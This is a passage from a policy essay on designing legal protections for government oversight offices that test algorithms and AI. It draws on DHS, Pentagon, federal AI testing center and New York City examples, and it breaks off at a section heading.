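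In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would close its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and two ombudsman offices, one for immigration detention and one for people applying for visas, green cards or citizenship. The three offices took complaints about the department's conduct and together employed roughly 300 people. A department spokesperson accused them of obstructing immigration enforcement. A technology department might make a similar accusation against an AI oversight unit that delays a launch.

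All three offices had a basis in statute. Advocacy groups sued in April, and in May the department told the court that the offices still existed and would perform their statutory duties. The department restored the offices itself under pressure from the lawsuit, but it still dismissed nearly all of the original staff and restarted the work with far fewer people.

The statutes gave the advocacy groups a legal claim that former cyber board members lacked and preserved a way for the public to complain, but they did not preserve the investigators' experience or keep work on open cases going. Two closures by the same department cannot show how often this happens. The comparison is useful mainly because the department faced different legal limits within the same few months.

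### Writing duties that are hard to move

A city that wants to protect its algorithm office could put the following rules in a law:

- The office itself must test high-risk tools and publish the results, and the commissioner may not assign this work to anyone else.
- The office must complete at least six full audits a year.
- Its head reports directly to the commissioner, and its staff work in the city, outside the division that buys or builds the tools.
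- The commissioner must give the council 90 days' notice, with reasons, before changing the office's mission, reporting line or location.
- The change takes effect only if the council approves it.
- If the council merges or replaces the office, the head, the staff, the records and all unfinished audits move to the new one.

The first rule keeps the commissioner from moving the office's work elsewhere while leaving the office open. The minimum number of audits lets a judge check compliance by counting, and it matches what four reviewers could complete if they worked only on full audits. But a fixed number can encourage the office to rush audits, so the law should also define what a full audit includes.

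A rule that fixes the unit's location is more useful if it covers the reporting line as well as the building. Otherwise, the commissioner could leave the staff where they are but make the unit's head report to the official who buys the software.

A notice requirement alone is weak protection, as the dismissal of the inspectors general showed. The Homeland Security Act lets the secretary reorganize most units 60 days after notifying Congress and explaining why, even if Congress does not respond. If the council's approval is required instead, the office stays as it is unless the council acts. Congress made the same change to the rules for presidential reorganization plans in 1984.

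The rule on mergers also protects the head's term. Hungary once used a reorganization to end its data protection commissioner's term early, and the European Union's highest court ruled against it.

Someone must be able to enforce these rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have rarely tested the limits of reorganization powers, perhaps because people struggle to show that a reorganization harmed them personally. The city's law could explicitly allow the council, or a resident with a pending complaint, to sue. State law may limit who can sue, so a designer should check it before relying on such a provision.

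### The case for leaving room to change

Governments have good reasons to reorganize. In 1947 a US Senate report counted 29 federal agencies lending money and 65 gathering statistics. President Barack Obama proposed merging six agencies that dealt with business and trade. Supporters of reorganization plans argue that a government this large needs a quick way to remove duplication, and that Congress often takes too long.

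An agency that can reorganize easily can also reverse its mistakes more easily. The Department of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service, whose officers guard passenger flights, to its immigration enforcement agency in 2003 and moved it back two years later. If each move had required a new statute, the air marshals might have stayed in the wrong place much longer.

The case against fixing a unit's mission in law is particularly strong for AI. A law written in 2022 might have required an office to test software that scores applications, but not AI agents that can send emails and change records on their own. The office could then spend its limited staff time on tests that no longer matter, and the commissioner could correctly say that agents were outside its legal mission. Strict rules would also make a badly run office harder to merge or close.

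The city can protect the office without writing every part of it into law. The most important parts to protect are its duty to test and publish, its reporting line and its right to finish work already under way. The head can choose the test methods and the internal teams. The law can describe tools by their possible effect on residents, so that the office's mission covers new kinds of software. The name matters less, although a new name can accompany a new mission, as happened at the British institute and the US federal testing center.

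The council could also review the law every five years, with the office continuing under the existing rules until members agree on new ones. A law that expires automatically would be riskier, because a mayor could close the office by persuading the council not to vote on renewal.

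## Securing access, publication and a say over deployment

An algorithm office can have a head who is hard to dismiss, a secure budget and legal protection against closure, and still have no effect on the fraud software. The commissioner can ask for its comments after signing the contract, offer a demonstration instead of the case records, and launch on schedule regardless of its findings. To influence the decision, the office needs to see the software in time and be able to tell people outside the department what it found.

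### Offices with influence but no authority

Margo Schlanger, a law professor at the University of Michigan, ran an office that lacked most of these powers and later studied others like it. In *Offices of Goodness*, Schlanger (2013) uses the title phrase for a small office inside an agency that promotes a value in tension with the agency's main mission. The value could be privacy, safety or anything else the agency might neglect. In the published version, Schlanger (2014) notes that a legislature can also protect such a value by using supervision and incentives to make many of the agency's employees pay attention to it, or by giving another agency a larger role.

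Schlanger's main example is the Homeland Security Department's civil rights office, which Schlanger led in 2010 and 2011. The department closed the office in 2025. The article follows four disputes over how officials shared information about the Occupy protest movement, when border agents could search travelers' laptops, whether Border Patrol agents should interpret Spanish for the police, and how long the National Counterterrorism Center could keep data.

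Such an office usually can't overrule the people who run operations, but Schlanger identifies nine tools it can use instead. It can join working groups, clear other units' documents, give advice, train staff, review programs and investigate complaints. It can also build outside support by meeting community groups, producing its own documents and reporting to Congress.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell, was struck by how much these offices could achieve by taking part in decisions, since officials often neglect a value because nobody mentions it. But he thought the offices might be helpless against deliberate abuse. A project manager who never thought to count false accusations may welcome the algorithm office's advice, but a commissioner who has seen the count and still wants to launch probably won't.

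Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, is more critical of the civil rights office. The legal scholar Shirin Sinnar interviewed more than forty people for a study of this office and two other overseers. In the laptop dispute, many reformers wanted border agents to have reasonable suspicion before searching a device. The department asked the civil rights office to assess the issue and accepted some of its procedural recommendations. But the office concluded that requiring suspicion could harm operations without a matching benefit for civil rights. It based the claim about harm to operations on "success stories" that others had given it, and Sinnar found no sign that it had checked them.

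A freedom of information request made this assessment public 18 months after the office completed it. Schlanger told Sinnar that the head of the office controlled the content of such assessments, but the Secretary's staff decided whether to publish the ones written for the Secretary.

### Staying useful and staying critical

Schlanger describes two ways for such an office to fail. Its agency may ignore it, or its staff may come to see things as the agency does. Trying to avoid being ignored can make the staff less critical. They need their colleagues' trust to get information and invitations to meetings, and, as Sinnar explains, they earn that trust by taking moderate positions and defending the agency in public.

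Some former staff thought Schlanger was too reluctant to ask the Secretary to settle disputes, which let the department's law enforcement branches ignore the office's recommendations. One said the office had "zero influence" in most of the policy areas it worked on. Schlanger's article explains the reluctance as a way to save political capital for later, since every appeal to the Secretary uses some up.

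ProPublica reports that staff avoided language that the new appointees might dislike and hesitated to open complaints about contentious cases, but the department still closed the office in 2025. The episode does not prove that candor is safer, since a bolder office might have closed even sooner. But the staff held back on some of their work and gained no lasting protection.

Both scholars had a stake in the subject. Schlanger had run the office, and Sinnar had co-written a report criticizing laptop searches at the border, which the article discloses. An adviser's successes are also hard to measure and easy for an outside critic to miss, because they tend to happen in meetings and private memos. For example, Schlanger, in *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, credits the office with a key role in improving policies against sexual abuse in immigration detention.

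Schlanger concludes that these offices depend on support from outsiders such as Congress, the courts and advocacy groups. Sinnar replies that an office cannot easily attract that support if its superiors control what it may tell outsiders. Sinnar sees more potential in reviewers who can take their findings to Congress and the public, and compares the civil rights office's powers in 2015 with those of two such reviewers.

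| Power | Homeland Security civil rights office | Justice Department inspector general | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| See government records | The department must "ensure" access to its own | The department must provide all of its records | The board may see records across federal agencies |
| Subpoena outsiders | No | Yes, for documents | Only through the Attorney General |
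| Testify to Congress without White House clearance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tell Congress about rejected advice | It reports the advice it gave and the response | It reports recommendations the department has not carried out | It reports policies adopted against its advice |

The inspector general's office used these powers to reveal that the FBI had for years used "exigent letters" to get customer records from phone companies on doubtful legal grounds. The FBI then stopped. Sinnar thinks the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report on the mass collection of phone records probably also added to the pressure for reform.

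Legal powers may not explain all of the difference. The inspector general's office already had a reputation for tough investigations, and its leader chose to focus on civil liberties. Even so, the office later complained of delays in getting information. Such reviewers also tend to start work after a program has begun. An algorithm office needs early access and an outside audience, but colleagues may stop inviting its staff to discussions if the staff might publish what they hear. Legal rights to information make the office less dependent on those invitations.

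### Powers before the launch

Besides the records of past cases, the office needs the contract, the vendor's test results and a copy of the fraud software that it can test without the project team watching. The vendor may claim that some of this is a trade secret, so the city should put testing rights into the contract before signing it.

Schlanger points out that a 2007 law required the Homeland Security Department to give its civil rights office the information it needed and advance notice of proposed policy changes. But the office had no easy way to appeal outside the department if someone refused. A city could give the commissioner ten working days to answer a request for records from its oversight office, and let that office report any refusal to the council.

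If the law only requires the department to "consult" the office before launch, one late email may be enough to comply. A stronger rule would withhold something the department needs until the office finishes its report. For example, the city's finance office could hold the vendor's launch payment until the report arrives, whether or not it is favorable. The law should also define a launch as the first time the software influences a decision about a real person. Otherwise, the department could avoid the rule by calling the launch a pilot, even while using the software on thousands of claims.

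The office's power to delay a deployment depends on the time limit. If an audit takes four months and the office has only 30 days, the commissioner can wait until the time runs out. A delay with no limit amounts to a veto. A limit of 120 days, starting when the office receives complete records, would give it enough time for the audit and give the department a reason to hand the records over quickly.

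The law must also specify what happens if the office misses the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the commissioner benefits from keeping the office short of staff. If it counts as refusal, an office that can finish only six full audits a year would block the seventh high-risk tool, even if the tool were excellent. The city could instead allow the launch but require the commissioner to sign a public statement that the independent test is incomplete.

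### Powers after the finding

The office should send its report to the council and the commissioner on the same day. The commissioner may attach a reply but not change the text. Congress set a similar rule for Homeland Security's privacy officer, whose reports were to reach Congress without prior comment or amendment by the department. In 2008 Justice Department lawyers concluded that executive branch officials could still review the drafts, because the president supervises the executive branch. A city does not face that constitutional objection, but its lawyers should check what the charter lets the mayor control.

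A department can also keep a report from the public by treating it as legal advice. Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals for the next administration, suggested moving the civil rights office's remaining work under Homeland Security's top lawyer. Schlanger warned that the department could then claim legal privilege over the office's advice and withhold it from Congress. The city's law could state that test results are never legal advice.

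A publication deadline protects the office from repeated requests for revision. The commissioner might have 30 days to correct errors and write a reply, and the office would publish on day 45 even without one. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the exact score that triggers a fraud check would help people avoid detection. The head of the office could remove such details and personal data, but should always publish the error rates.

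The law could require a commissioner who rejects a finding to explain why in writing before the launch. The explanation should respond to the specific finding and name the person who made the decision. The commissioner would still be free to launch, but could not claim later that nobody knew about the problem.

Published findings can also help people in court. Sinnar notes that judges cited the Justice Department inspector general's criticisms of terrorist watchlists when allowing lawsuits over the lists to proceed. The government later agreed to give more notice to people challenging their place on the No Fly List. A resident wrongly flagged by the fraud software could use an algorithm office's report in the same way.

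### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has had many of these powers for decades. It is part of the Defense Department, which also develops and buys the weapons being tested. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office approves their plans and judges the results. Operational tests check whether a weapon works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests measure the damage when real munitions hit a target.

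Congress created the office in 1983 to advise the defense secretary on these tests, according to MeriTalk. Legislators worried that the armed services tested weapons poorly and that Congress did not get the information it needed, according to a 2025 press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

The law gives the director an unusually strong position for someone inside a department:

- The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal.
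- The director can speak to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval and can see all the records the job requires.
- A major weapon cannot begin operational testing until the director has approved the test plan in writing.
- The department cannot decide to start full production until the defense secretary and the congressional defense committees have the director's report on the weapon.
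- The director sends an annual report to Congress, and the defense secretary may comment on it.

The director cannot stop the department from buying a weapon, even one that performed badly, but Congress will have the test report before the department decides. Under the same arrangement, an algorithm office could make the commissioner wait for its report and could send that report to the council, but the commissioner would still make the final decision.

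Some evidence suggests that this worked. In 1997 GAO examined 13 weapons programs and concluded that the office's oversight made realistic and thorough tests more likely. GAO found that the office's effectiveness rested on its independence, including its right to report directly to Congress. Case studies cannot establish how the same weapons would have fared without the office, and better tests do not guarantee better decisions. But the finding is directly relevant to AI testing because it concerns the quality of tests inside the department that wanted the product.

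In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office sharply. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered it to end all "non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately, on the grounds that they affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly.

According to Military Times (2025), the office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that the order left 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Hegseth also ordered the removal of most of the office's 100 to 200 contract staff and expected to save about $300 million a year.

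The number of people in the office fell by about half, but its authorized civilian posts fell by 76 percent, from 126 to 30. The figure of 126 comes from a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that cites GAO. The letter puts the budget cut at almost 80 percent.

Hegseth chose Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties. Quade knew the work well, but came from one of the services whose weapons the office reviews.

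GAO found in 2026 that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing for 173 weapon systems. Divided evenly among all civilian staff, that is about two systems for each of the 82 employees before the cut and nearly six for each of the 30 who remain. The real load is heavier because some of these employees do administrative work.

The office also lost standing. Its senior civilians had dealt with the military leaders of weapons programs on more equal terms, and GAO found that losing them affected how relevant the armed services considered the office to their decisions, according to the Warren letter. An algorithm office could have a similar problem if it sends a junior analyst to challenge a division director.

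Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO also found weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they worked and could survive an attack. Commanders cannot plan around a fault that nobody has documented, and Congress may not know to ask about it.

Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon scrapped its public weapons-testing reports in August 2026. The federal testing center's reports also stopped that year. A city's law should therefore require the algorithm office to publish its reports as well as send them to the council, since council members may have their own reasons to withhold a report.

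The office kept its legal powers after the cut but had far fewer people to use them. The statute requires "sufficient professional staff" without giving a number, so Hegseth had considerable room to decide what was sufficient. His defenders can point out that the armed services have their own testers and that slow testing may make troops wait for better equipment. Some of the office's work may well have been redundant. But the memo treated the office's legal duties as the limit of what it should do, even though performing them well may require work that no statute mentions.

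### Chief AI officers

US federal agencies combine promotion and oversight of AI in a single job. In a March 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Each officer had to coordinate the agency's use of AI, encourage innovation and manage the risks. An agency could give the role to someone who already had another job, such as its chief information officer, who may be responsible for many of the systems under review.

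OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum kept the officers and many of the safeguards but put more emphasis on adopting AI. A White House fact sheet described the officers' new role as "change agents and AI advocates".

| Rule | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI gets the strictest checks | AI that affects people's rights or safety, as two separate categories | One "high-impact" category, where AI output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety |
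| Independent review | The chief AI officer, an AI oversight board or a testing office reviews the system, if it was not directly involved in development | Someone within the agency who was not involved in development reviews the system as part of an impact assessment |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing and must report this to OMB | The chief AI officer keeps this power and must still track and report waivers |
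| Deadline for existing systems | December 2024 | April 2026 |

Both memoranda treat reviewers as independent if they did not help develop the system, even if they work for the same boss as those who did. Under GAO's auditing standards, a shared reporting line can itself threaten independence. The city's algorithm office would satisfy either memorandum even if the commissioner could rewrite its report.

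The waiver rule creates another conflict. An officer can waive a safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but the same officer must increase the agency's use of AI. Biber's argument about measurable goals implies that the officer will favor adoption. The 2025 memorandum also lets these officers exempt some small, temporary pilots from the usual safeguards.

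Early compliance with the 2024 rules was slow. That December, agencies' public inventories listed 227 uses of AI that could affect rights or safety, and OMB extended the deadline by up to a year for roughly 200 of them. Some agencies may have needed the time to test their systems properly, and the extensions do not prove that the systems were unsafe. The systems could stay in use in the meantime, which is easier for a department than delaying a launch.

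A single officer does have the early access that makes nesting attractive. Agencies could keep that benefit but have someone with no adoption targets, such as a senior privacy or civil rights official, decide whether to grant waivers. Publishing each waiver in full, with the requester's name, would also help outsiders notice an officer who grants too many.

### Whether the unit should be able to refuse

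Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that an oversight body needs the power to block a system. They are writing about general-purpose AI in British policing, meaning systems built on large language models that can attempt almost any task. A police force might use one to summarize witness statements or sort reports of crime.

Relins and Birks argue that the usual safeguards work poorly for these systems. Testers can measure a face-matching tool's error rate, but they have no agreed standard for a correct summary, and a summary may mislead by leaving out one important fact. A human reviewer would have to redo much of the work to notice the omission, and so lose the time the tool was supposed to save. They therefore want police forces to pause operational use until researchers have developed suitable tests for specific police tasks.

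An independent body would decide when to end the pause. Relins and Birks want it to have "the standing to say no", because everyone else involved has a reason to approve. Companies want sales, police forces need to save time, and ministers have promised greater efficiency. The body could set conditions for each use, require new tests when the underlying model changes and suspend a system already in operation. It would publish its methods and reasoning so that outsiders could check its work. No country yet has a body with all these features at the necessary scale.

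The paper makes a good case that advice alone is weak, but it does not compare bodies that have a veto with bodies that lack one. Relins and Birks also call for evidence "sufficient to characterize" how the AI behaves in specific policing contexts, but they do not give an acceptable error rate or number of trials. If testers can never agree on what makes a summary correct, the pause could become permanent. A force could make some progress by testing narrower questions, such as how often summaries omit a threat of violence that trained readers had marked in the original statements.

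A body with a veto but no responsibility for services may also be too cautious. The victims and the press can identify its mistake when it approves a harmful tool, but nobody knows exactly who would have benefited from a useful tool it blocked.

Suppose that each month the fraud software would let the city process 2,000 more claims but would flag 50 honest people. Blocking it for six months would spare 300 people a false accusation and leave up to 12,000 claims waiting longer. The block may still be right, since a false accusation can cost someone their rent money. But the algorithm office will hear mainly about the accusations, while the commissioner hears mainly about the backlog.

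The office could be required to include in every refusal an estimate of the losses from delay. It could also approve part of a system, for example by letting the software speed up simple claims while a person decides which claims to investigate for fraud. A refusal could expire after six months unless the office renews it with new reasons.

The city could let the office refuse only tools that can take away someone's benefits, home or liberty, and let the mayor override a refusal in writing. The mayor is responsible for both the false accusations and the backlog, so has more reason than the office or the commissioner to weigh them against each other. The override should take effect only after the city has published the office's report and the mayor's reasons, so that residents can object before the software makes decisions about them.

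## Two American AI oversight units in practice

The US government has tested AI models inside the Commerce Department since the Biden administration, and New York City has tried to supervise its own algorithms since 2018. Few of the protections described so far applied in either place, so officials had several ways to influence the units. The methods they chose give some idea of which ones a designer should worry about.

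### The federal testing center up to mid-2026

The Commerce Department announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. No statute created the institute. According to ABC News, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

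In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center became the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to help protect American companies from foreign rules that the government considered burdensome. This gave the center a dual mandate with potentially conflicting duties, because a serious flaw it finds in an American model could give a foreign regulator a reason to restrict that model.

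The center kept testing models under its new name. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the center as the government's main AI testing unit, which evaluated advanced models before their release and told the public about their capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, had worked with it since its early days.

In April 2026 the center's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days of starting. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out on the fourth day because of ties to Anthropic.

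A government has good reason to worry when the person in charge of testing a company's models has close ties to it. But officials can check for such ties before they appoint someone, and they could have kept Burns out of any test of Anthropic's models. Anthropic was also in an open dispute with the administration, which had declared it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dismissal may have been about a conflict of interest, political loyalty or both. Either way, the center's staff learned that their director could be dismissed within a week.

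Around the time Chris Fall took over as director, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays an article in The Information, a technology news site. The two were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official described the invitation anonymously. If the account is right, the head of the parent department volunteered to share control of the center.

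### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the article. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order. The order called for a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. The center would still evaluate models and share the results within the government.

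The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the center could have left out the dangerous details and still published its overall findings, a much smaller restriction than pausing every report. The pause had no fixed end date. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News reported that the center was still not publishing its research.

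Congress had to ask for the reports because no law entitled it to them. The Pentagon's test office, by contrast, must send Congress an annual report, and the 2025 staff cuts did not change that requirement.

People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work the center was already doing. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, and did not name the center among the agencies developing it. A government can make a unit less important by giving new work to others, without closing the unit or removing its existing duties. But Gold Eagle concerns software security in general, so leaving the center out may have been an ordinary division of labor.

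Fall resigned on July 20, three months after taking the job. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to CNBC without giving a reason, and The Hill reported that the position was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting director and kept the NIST job.

An acting head with another job was also a weakness at the Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Raman's case is milder, because NIST does not sell or deploy AI models. But Raman also has to run and fund an institute, and may be less willing than a full-time director to fight with the White House over one unit's report. The center also lost some protection, because the official who would normally hear its director's complaints now holds both posts.

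### Reporting to the White House

By October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence."

On October 12, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press article in which two former government officials, also speaking anonymously, said officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

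The two accounts are compatible but describe slightly different changes, since a planned transfer of three people is more formal than a request to keep a White House office informed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

| Event | What is established | What rests on unnamed officials or remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Director's removal, April | The center hired a director who lost the job within days | The White House's role, and Anthropic ties as the reason |
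| End of public reports, June | The center stopped publishing its evaluations | Who gave the instruction, and why |
| Next director's resignation, July | The Commerce Department confirmed it | The reason |
| Third name, by October | The center now uses it | Nothing important |
| Reporting to the White House, October and November | The White House has not publicly described the arrangement | The planned transfer and the informal reporting line |

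Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the move to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Supporters and critics of the move could both be right, because supporters focus on the center's influence inside the government, while critics mainly worry about whether anyone outside can trust its results. A tester who can speak directly to Kratsios may find it easier to stop a dangerous release than one who has to go through NIST and the Commerce Department, and the White House also has great influence over budgets. But the move could also leave the public knowing less.

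An oversight unit can gain independence by moving to a host with no deployment goals, but the White House has such goals too. In a statement to the Associated Press, it promised "continued U.S. leadership" in AI. In September the president had asked AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration had not explained how it would check compliance. A critical report from the center could suggest that self-policing was not working.

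The center may now have too many bosses. Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross all have some claim to direct its work, and in October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. If any of the first four could block a report, and each independently approved 80 percent of them, only about 41 percent would be published. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a unit with several supervisors could publish less even if each supervisor is fairly open.

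An informal arrangement is also hard for outsiders to examine. If the Commerce Secretary signs an order changing the center's reporting line, Congress can read it and ask about it. A verbal request may leave no document. New public reports, a permanent director and a larger budget would be evidence that the supporters are right. The first two were still missing in November, although the arrangement was only weeks old.

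### The House bill

Congress could give the center a firmer legal basis by putting it into law. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032.

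That is twice the most the center could receive in fiscal 2026, but it is only an authorization, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a larger sum and promised to work on it.

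The bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing this limit too, and again withdrew the amendment. A unit at risk of losing staff needs a legal minimum staffing level, and the cap could stop it from growing even if Congress funded more hires.

At the end of June, the bill had cleared the committee but not the full House. Obernolte spoke of getting it ready for "some floor action", which suggests the sponsors expected more changes first. To become law, it would need to pass both chambers and either be signed by the president or survive a veto.

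Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would put the center into law and override many state AI laws. Combining the two could help if supporters of one part accept the other to get what they want. But the dispute over state laws could delay a measure that passed the committee without opposition.

A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it might not fix the problems of 2026. Lawmakers would also need to require the center to publish by a deadline, limit the reasons for dismissing its director, and specify who takes over during a vacancy and to whom the center reports. The deadline is probably the most urgent, because a director protected from dismissal could still lack permission to publish, and a clear duty to publish would bind even an acting director.

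### How much the federal case can prove

Officials dismissed the center's director, held back its reports and changed its mission. According to anonymous accounts, they also changed whom its staff answer to. None of this required cutting its budget. The most important missing safeguard was a legal duty to publish, because the reports stopped while the center still had a director, staff and models to test.

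This does not prove that anyone suppressed a finding. No public evidence connects the June instruction to a bad result for a particular company, and nobody has shown that an official rewrote a report. The center may even have had more influence after June if its confidential results persuaded a developer to delay a model. Outsiders cannot tell what happened, which is a good reason to require publication.

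The case also cannot show that a separate agency would have done better. The same administration dismissed members of independent commissions and cut most of the staff from offices created by statute. The center's place in the Commerce Department made it easier to change, but a president determined to control AI policy might have found another way. A fairer comparison would follow several testing institutes with different legal protections through similar political disputes.

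### New York City's first attempts

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 49 of 2018* (2018) created a task force to study automated decision systems, software that makes or helps make decisions about people. The council passed the law in December 2017, and Mayor Bill de Blasio returned it unsigned the next month. The law made exceptions for proprietary information and for information that would interfere with police investigations. The exception for proprietary information could cover much of what a reviewer would want to know about a vendor's software.

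The task force did not meet in public for nearly a year and took 18 months to produce its report, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer in 2019 at the task force's suggestion. Mayor Eric Adams cut the post in 2022, and the new Office of Technology and Innovation took over its responsibilities.

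Oversight of the city's algorithms thus passed to an office whose main job is to promote and run technology. Adams did not need the council's consent because an executive order had created the post. He was combining several of the city's technology functions at the time, so he was probably not reacting to something the algorithms officer had found. De Blasio and Adams were both Democrats, which suggests that a new leader can drop a predecessor's office even without a change of party.

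In October 2023 the technology office published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. It later said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not establish which of those it had finished and which it had only started. Supporters of a new oversight office complained in a New York City Council announcement that the plan's guidance was voluntary and lacked enforcement. A spokesperson for the technology office replied that it had taken "real-world, substantive actions" by convening experts, holding public listening sessions and issuing preliminary guidance.

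Among other faults, the city's business chatbot advised business owners to break the law. A reviewer could have found the legal errors before launch by asking the chatbot common questions and comparing its answers with the city's rules. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, called the $500,000 tool "functionally unusable" and got rid of it. City Hall and the technology office did not respond when City & State asked whether the city had found any other inappropriate uses of AI.

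### The proposal for a new office

In February 2024, New York City Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the technology committee, introduced *Int. No. 199*, a bill for an oversight office. The original text called it the Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity.

| Design choice | The original bill | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The technology commissioner sets up the office after consulting the commissioner of investigation | The technology commissioner can shape an office that reviews the department's own tools |
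| Director | The mayor appoints the director, with no fixed term and no limits on dismissal | The mayor can probably dismiss the director at will |
| Vacancy | The mayor must appoint a replacement within 90 days | The post should not stay empty for long, but the bill sets no penalty for delay |
| Staff | The mayor appoints them or the technology commissioner designates them | The director may have little say over the team |
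| Access | The office analyzes the data and tools that agencies provide | An agency may be able to withhold something important |
| Publication | The office posts a report every quarter and sends it to the mayor and the council's speaker | The public sees a summary of the findings, unless another law prevents it |
| Deployment | The office assesses tools before launch | The agency does not have to wait for the result |

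Apart from the publication rule, this is a weak design for an office that has to criticize city agencies, though it would have suited an adviser whose findings agencies welcomed. The first report could also come up to a year after the law took effect, and by then the city might have launched dozens of tools.

The bill required the technology commissioner to consult the commissioner of investigation, who heads the city's anti-corruption agency and already had more protection from dismissal than the bill offered the new director. Strauber (2025), in *Preliminary Budget Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber*, explained that the mayor had to state reasons for removing the commissioner of investigation and let the commissioner respond. Strauber wanted the law to also require cause and the council's approval, which would let the council hold a public hearing on the mayor's reasons.

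The technology office objected to Gutiérrez's bill at a hearing on October 28, 2024. Its representative, Alex Foard, testified that the office was already developing a process to assess AI risks under the action plan. According to citymeetings.nyc's transcript, *Feedback on Introduction 199*, Foard warned that the bill "may unintentionally dismantle" this work and the staffing behind the city's annual list of algorithmic tools. Foard also thought the new office would take over some of the investigative and enforcement duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights.

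The concern about overlap was reasonable, because if a resident complained that fraud software discriminated, two offices might investigate the same decision and reach different conclusions. Clear rules for sharing cases could solve that problem. The risk-assessment process is less convincing as a substitute for a new office, because the technology office would have been reviewing tools for a mayor who wanted the city to use more AI.

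Gutiérrez asked what the bill would dismantle and why the technology office opposed it when the mayor seemed to support a similar state bill (citymeetings.nyc, *discussion of intro 199 and the proposed office of algorithmic data*, 2024). In response, the office described its work on risk assessments and its efforts to fit them into existing frameworks.

Darío Maestro, a lawyer at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, supported the new office at the same hearing. In citymeetings.nyc's *discussion on the role of the office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024), Maestro accepted that the city might need to sort out overlapping functions, but worried that a companion bill on AI standards relied too much on the technology office, which had a "somewhat erratic record" of carrying out AI laws. Maestro also complained that the bills did not specify audit criteria, without which the office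 could call a short questionnaire an audit.

### What the council passed

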